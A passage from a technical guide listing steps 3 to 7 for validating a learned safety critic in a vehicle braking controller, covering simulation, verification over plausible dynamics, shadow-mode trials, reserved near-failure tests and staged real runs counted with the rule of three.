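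3. **Test the training method in simulation.** Give the simulated log the same gaps as the real one, then compare the learned region with a grid or with a critic trained on the hidden failures. This can reveal whether the method tends toward false safety or over-conservatism, but not whether the simulated brakes match the real ones.
4. **Verify the region over a range of plausible dynamics.** Any counterexample identifies a state to exclude or a physical quantity to measure.
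5. **Run the critic in the background while the usual driver stays in control.** This reveals how often it would interrupt normal driving, but not how often it would miss a danger.
6. **Use the reserved near-failures.** These can reveal errors close to the real boundary. If the engineers adjust the critic in response, they need new events for the next test.
7. **Run the complete controller where a failure is harmless.** Start well inside the region and move toward the boundary. Then count clean runs under the intended conditions and apply the rule of three, starting again from zero after any change to the controller or critic.
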